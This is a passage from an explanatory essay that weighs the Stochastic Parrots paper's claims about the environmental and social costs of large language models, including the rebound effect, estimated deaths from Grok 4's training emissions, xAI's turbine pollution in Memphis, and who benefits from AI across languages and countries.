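Reported emissions can also be too low, because accounting rules let a company offset fossil power used in Georgia in July by buying certificates for clean power generated in Montana in November. One analysis that Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford cite found that large technology companies' data centers can emit over 600% more than the companies report.

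### Why efficiency has not reduced the total

This growth happened while AI was becoming much more efficient. Google says it cut the energy used by its median Gemini prompt 33-fold in one year. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) cites this figure alongside Google's warning that rising energy demand from AI may make it harder to reduce emissions. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year.

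Total energy use can rise even as each task takes less energy, because the total is the number of tasks multiplied by the energy per task. If the energy per task falls 13-fold while people run 20 times as many tasks, the total rises by about half. It also rises if they switch to harder tasks or larger models.

The rebound effect is an increase in use, caused by greater efficiency, that cancels some or all of the saving. In the extreme case, total consumption rises. Economists call this Jevons' paradox after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that better steam engines had led to more coal burning. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound requires both an improvement in efficiency and elastic demand, meaning that people buy more when the price falls. For total consumption to grow, a 1% fall in price must raise use by more than 1%.

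In the podcast interview, Strubell said that Google's forecast ignored this effect and that its authors did not seem to be aware of it. They had mentioned it in a footnote to their 2021 paper, where they acknowledged that cheaper training might lead more people to train models and use more energy. They preferred that risk to continuing to use inefficient models. But they did not include the effect in their forecast a year later.

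*Expert Assessment* (2025), a review of AI's environmental risks, calls the rebound effect one of the most empirically supported mechanisms of harm, but its claim that companies systematically reinvest efficiency gains in growth is too strong as a general rule. Efficiency nearly kept up with demand between 2010 and 2018, when the computing capacity of the world's data centers grew by 550% and their energy use by only 6%. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford more carefully call a rise in AI's total consumption "highly plausible" and acknowledge that similar alarms during the dot-com boom proved false.

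Efficiency is also only one possible cause of AI's growth. ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Most people use free chatbots, so a lower price cannot have attracted them directly. Many presumably came because the models had become more useful. Lower costs did help companies offer the service free, and Ostrovsky writes that larger models have more than used up the savings. None of these papers estimates how much computing power companies would have bought at the old level of efficiency, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth is rebound.

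Masley, in *Jevons' Paradox*, objects to treating such a rebound as simply bad, since people benefit from the extra use. That may be true, but the rebound is still a problem for the paper's proposed remedy of greater efficiency. AI has become far more efficient since 2021, yet its energy use has risen. Efficiency makes each task cheaper and cleaner, but lowering total emissions would also require cleaner electricity or a limit on companies' computing.

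## Who bears the costs and who gets the benefits

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that poorer people suffer most from climate change and gain little from language models. The first point is true, but it applies to emissions from any source. The second is specific to AI, and it has become less true since 2021. For instance, Dhivehi speakers have had machine translation since 2022, though people in rich countries still use AI much more.

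### Who suffers from climate change

In *Climate Inequality Report 2025*, Chancel, Mohren and colleagues (2025) project that the poorest half of the world's population will bear about 74% of relative income losses from climate change by 2050, and the richest tenth about 3%. The poorest half causes about 10% of global emissions through its consumption, while the richest tenth causes nearly 47%.

These shares count each loss as a percentage of income. Counting in dollars gives more weight to rich countries, which have more to lose. Science Focus' *The US is now paying more than any other country* covers a 2026 study by Marshall Burke and colleagues that ranked the United States first in lost economic output.

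Deaths from warming are spread very unevenly. In *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon*, Bressler (2025) estimates how many people one extra ton of CO2 kills through higher temperatures. Low- and lower-middle-income countries suffer 83% of these deaths, and Europe 2%. According to ProPublica, which used Bressler's data, Niger has 0.3% of the world's people but would suffer 4% of the deaths, while the United States has 4.2% of the people and would suffer at most 1%.

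The same pattern appears within rich countries. Clausing, Knittel and Wolfram (2025), in *Who Bears the Burden of Climate Inaction?*, estimate that climate change costs the average American household $400 to $900 a year, counting only some of the harms. They find that it typically burdens lower-income households most.

The paper's forecast that the Maldives will probably be under water by 2100 now looks too simple. Jovane, Correia and colleagues, in *Atolls and their lagoons and islands*, a chapter of the United Nations' third World Ocean Assessment, cite surveys of 244 atoll islands over the past 30 years. The islands generally grew as sediment built up, even though the sea rose about 3 millimeters a year.

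An island can become uninhabitable long before it disappears. Jovane and colleagues expect the sea to wash over most atoll islands every year by mid-century, eroding them and spoiling their drinking water. Researchers at the University of Plymouth modeled the effect of 158 past storms on one Maldivian island. Only one of those storms would flood the island at today's sea level, but ten would by 2050, so serious floods might come every two to three years instead of every 25. The model leaves out natural adjustment, though, and floods can deposit sand that raises the ground.

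The capital, Malé, has less room to adapt in this way because it is densely built up. It stands about a meter above the sea, and 95% of its land could be at risk of flooding by 2100, according to MV+'s *95% of Malé at Risk of Flooding by 2100, Report Warns* (2026).

### The harm from one training run

A ton of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from a data center, an aircraft or a cement plant, so the premise about climate harm applies to every industry and is no reason to single out language models. According to Nature Asia's summary of the Burke study, one long-haul flight a year over the past decade will cause about $25,000 of damage by 2100. Masley estimates that making a year's worth of iPhones emits about 12 million tons, or 78 times the higher estimate for training Grok 4.

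This objection does not excuse AI companies, because a practice can be common and still be unfair. But it means that the case against language models in particular depends on how much harm they cause and what people get in return.

Bressler's figures allow a rough estimate of the harm. Every 7,309 tons of CO2 causes one expected death between 2025 and 2300, and about half of these deaths occur within a century. Training Grok 4 emitted an estimated 73,000 to 154,000 tons, so it would cause about 10 to 21 deaths, 8 to 17 of them in low- and lower-middle-income countries. For GPT-3, the same calculation gives less than a tenth of one death.

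These numbers are very uncertain. Bressler assumes that people in hot countries will become richer and better able to protect themselves. Without that assumption, 2,542 tons are enough to cause a death, and the estimated toll from Grok 4 rises to between 29 and 61. The estimate also leaves out deaths from floods, drought and disease. The US Environmental Protection Agency told ProPublica that Bressler's method was "an exercise in moral posturing, not rigorous science" and failed to account for the uncertainty of long-term forecasts, but climate scientists told ProPublica that the measure was valid.

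To express the harm in money, someone must decide how much a loss to a poor person counts. Bressler compares four methods, which give these results for Grok 4:

| Method | Damage per ton | At 73,000 tons | At 154,000 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value lives in proportion to national income (EPA, 2023) | $237 | $17 million | $36 million |
| Value all lives equally | $380 | $28 million | $59 million |
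| Count a dollar lost by a poor person as a greater loss of well-being | $3,567 | $260 million | $549 million |
| Also give extra weight to the well-being of the worst-off | $11,839 | $862 million | $1.8 billion |

The number of deaths is the same in every row. At the higher emissions estimate, paying for the climate damage would add about 7% to the $490 million training cost under the EPA's method, but more than double it under the third method.

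Whether xAI should have trained the model depends both on these sums and on whether gains to users can justify deaths among people who get nothing in return. Burke's team note that damage calculations do not settle the moral and legal question of who owes what.

A company should still avoid harm that it could cheaply prevent. Masley calculates that the same training run would have emitted about 62,000 tons on California's grid. By Bressler's estimate, using gas turbines instead caused about 13 additional deaths. Small harms also add up, and if the world's AI data centers emitted 111 million tons in a year, which is a rough upper limit, those emissions would cause about 15,000 deaths.

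### Lissack's objection about benefits

Michael Lissack, a philosopher of science, criticized a draft of the Stochastic Parrots paper in *The Slodderwetenschap (Sloppy Science) of Stochastic Parrots* (2021) for listing the costs of training without saying how often developers incur them or what they get in return. This is a fair criticism of section 3, which never estimates the value of a large model.

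Lissack also attributed to "Stochastic Parrots" a principle drawn from the philosopher John Rawls, that an action is fair only if it benefits the worst-off. The paper's argument does not require a principle that strong, because a person can object to imposing flood damage on the Maldives for other people's benefit without believing that every project must help the poorest.

Lissack's point about indirect benefits is harder to answer. In Bressler's model, expected income growth cuts the number of deaths per ton of carbon dioxide by about two-thirds. If language models speed up growth in poor countries, they could save lives there even among people who never use them. Bentze (2025) and other World Bank economists likewise find that growth protects people from climate change, although it also produces emissions. Lissack gave no evidence that language models would have this effect.

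### Pollution, water and electricity bills

Section 3 of the paper discusses climate harm but not the local effects of data centers, which later writers have added to the argument. The location of the pollution matters a great deal for these effects, because exhaust from a gas turbine mainly harms people who live downwind.

The best-known case is around Memphis, Tennessee, where xAI built its Colossus data center near Boxtown, a mostly Black neighborhood, and ran it on gas turbines. The company also gets power from turbines in Southaven, across the state line in Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organization, is suing over the Southaven turbines, which it says xAI runs without the required air permits. Each year, the plant allegedly emits more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde, which causes cancer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss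 lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*.

On October 30, 2026, Judge Debra Brown refused to dismiss the NAACP's turbine lawsuit against xAI and rejected the argument that the turbines are "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air pollution rules. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out that the ruling does not decide whether xAI broke the law. xAI has told a federal appeals court that the military relies on Grok for targeting.

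The Trump administration has sided with xAI in the NAACP's pollution lawsuit. In October, the court refused the administration's request to dismiss the suit, according to *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). Moltzen (2026) reports in *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* that the Justice Department also filed a claim against the NAACP that month, asking the court to declare that the government can end the case.

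Some evidence favors the company. Air tests that the city of Memphis commissioned in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they measured. The Southern Environmental Law Center objected that the tests left out ozone, a main component of smog.

In *The Unpaid Toll* (2024), Han, Wu and colleagues estimated that air pollution linked to US data centers could cause more than $20 billion a year in health costs by 2030. They found that the cost per household could be 200 times higher in the worst-affected communities than in less affected ones, and that poorer communities bear a disproportionate share. The 200-fold figure compares more and less affected communities, so it does not measure the average gap between rich and poor households.

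AI's water use may also burden local communities, depending on how scarce water is where it is drawn. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 used about 750 million liters, roughly a quarter of it to produce the electricity. According to Stanford HAI, answering a year of requests with OpenAI's GPT-4o may use more water than 12 million people need for drinking. That comparison makes the amount sound larger than it is, since people drink only a small fraction of the water they use.

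Higher electricity bills hurt poorer households more, because they spend a larger share of their income on power. The independent market monitor for PJM, a grid serving 13 states and Washington, DC, attributed $9.3 billion of the grid's 2025–26 capacity costs to data centers. Capacity costs are payments to power plants for being available when demand peaks.

But researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group found in 2025 that prices tended to rise less in states where electricity demand grew. Both findings can be right, because new customers help pay for a grid with spare capacity but drive up prices when supply runs short. Microsoft promised in January 2026 to pay enough for electricity that its data centers would not raise residents' bills.

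### Dhivehi, Sudanese Arabic and large models

Speakers of Dhivehi and Sudanese Arabic may not need large models of their own, because one model can serve many languages. Bender and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but found mixed evidence for it. One study they cite tested four languages with little data, and a multilingual version of BERT beat single-language models trained on comparable amounts of text. In another, single-language models generally did better across 29 tasks.

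Google's GShard, which appears in the *Stochastic Parrots* table of large models, provides stronger evidence for sharing. Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained models to translate 100 languages into English. Languages with little training text, which *Stochastic Parrots* raises concerns about, gained most from a larger model because it could apply patterns from languages with more text. The largest version beat separate models for each language by an average of 13.5 BLEU points. It also took less computing time to train than the hundred separate models would have needed together.

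This result also supports the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg, who endorsed most of the Stochastic Parrots paper but thought it was wrong to focus on size. Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that environmental cost depends on efficiency, and that smaller models could waste more energy in total. One commenter who disputed much of his critique agreed on this point. Goldberg and Lissack both called the paper one-sided. Another commenter replied that most researchers assume, without saying so, that bigger models are better, and nobody calls their work one-sided.

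Google Translate added Dhivehi and 23 other languages in May 2022, using a large multilingual model trained on text in these languages without any example translations. Google acknowledged that the results were imperfect. Still, Dhivehi speakers benefited from a large model within about a year of the paper being published, which undermines the paper's use of Dhivehi as an example.

Speakers of Sudanese Arabic have gained less. Meta's *No Language Left Behind* (2022) covered about 200 languages, including Egyptian, Moroccan and Tunisian Arabic, but not Sudanese. People in Sudan can use chatbots in standard Arabic, but they learn standard Arabic mainly at school, so the chatbots are least useful to those with little education.

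Model quality still varies by language. On a professionally translated test of general knowledge, OpenAI's GPT-5 answered about 90% of questions correctly in Arabic and 81% in Yoruba, a major Nigerian language, according to its 2025 system card. The model is probably less accurate in languages with much less text than Yoruba, but the test does not include them.

### Who uses AI

People without internet access can't directly use a language model, even one that works well in their language. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14.1% in the "Global South". The gap had widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points in six months.

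OpenAI's data are more encouraging. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. But use in the lowest-income countries started from a low base, so the gap in the share of people who use AI could still be widening.

Google DeepMind (2026), in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone*, reports a randomized trial of its Gemini tutor in one of the world's poorest countries. Eight weeks of teacher-led use raised math scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. This is direct evidence that large models can benefit people in poor countries. But stronger students gained most. And because Sierra Leone's official language is English, the trial provides little evidence about children who study in a language that AI handles badly.

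### Who can do the research

The premise that high costs limit access to research still holds for the largest models. In Section 3, "Stochastic Parrots" raises concerns about a $150,000 experiment. Training Grok 4 cost more than 3,000 times as much, which no university could afford.

Researchers can download an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, and adapt it to their own language rather than train one from scratch. By Sebastian Raschka's calculation in December 2026, the best of these models was about three months behind the best closed ones. Running such a model still requires expensive hardware, and its developer has already chosen the languages and text it was trained on.

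Governments have also started to provide public computing, as Strubell and colleagues proposed. The United States launched a pilot of its National AI Research Resource in 2024. India has made more than 38,000 GPUs available to researchers and companies at a subsidized price of less than a dollar an hour.

These programs are large enough for many useful projects, but too small to compete with the leading companies. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 246 million GPU-hours. India would have to devote all 38,000 chips to one model for about nine months to match that, or longer if some of them are slower than xAI's.
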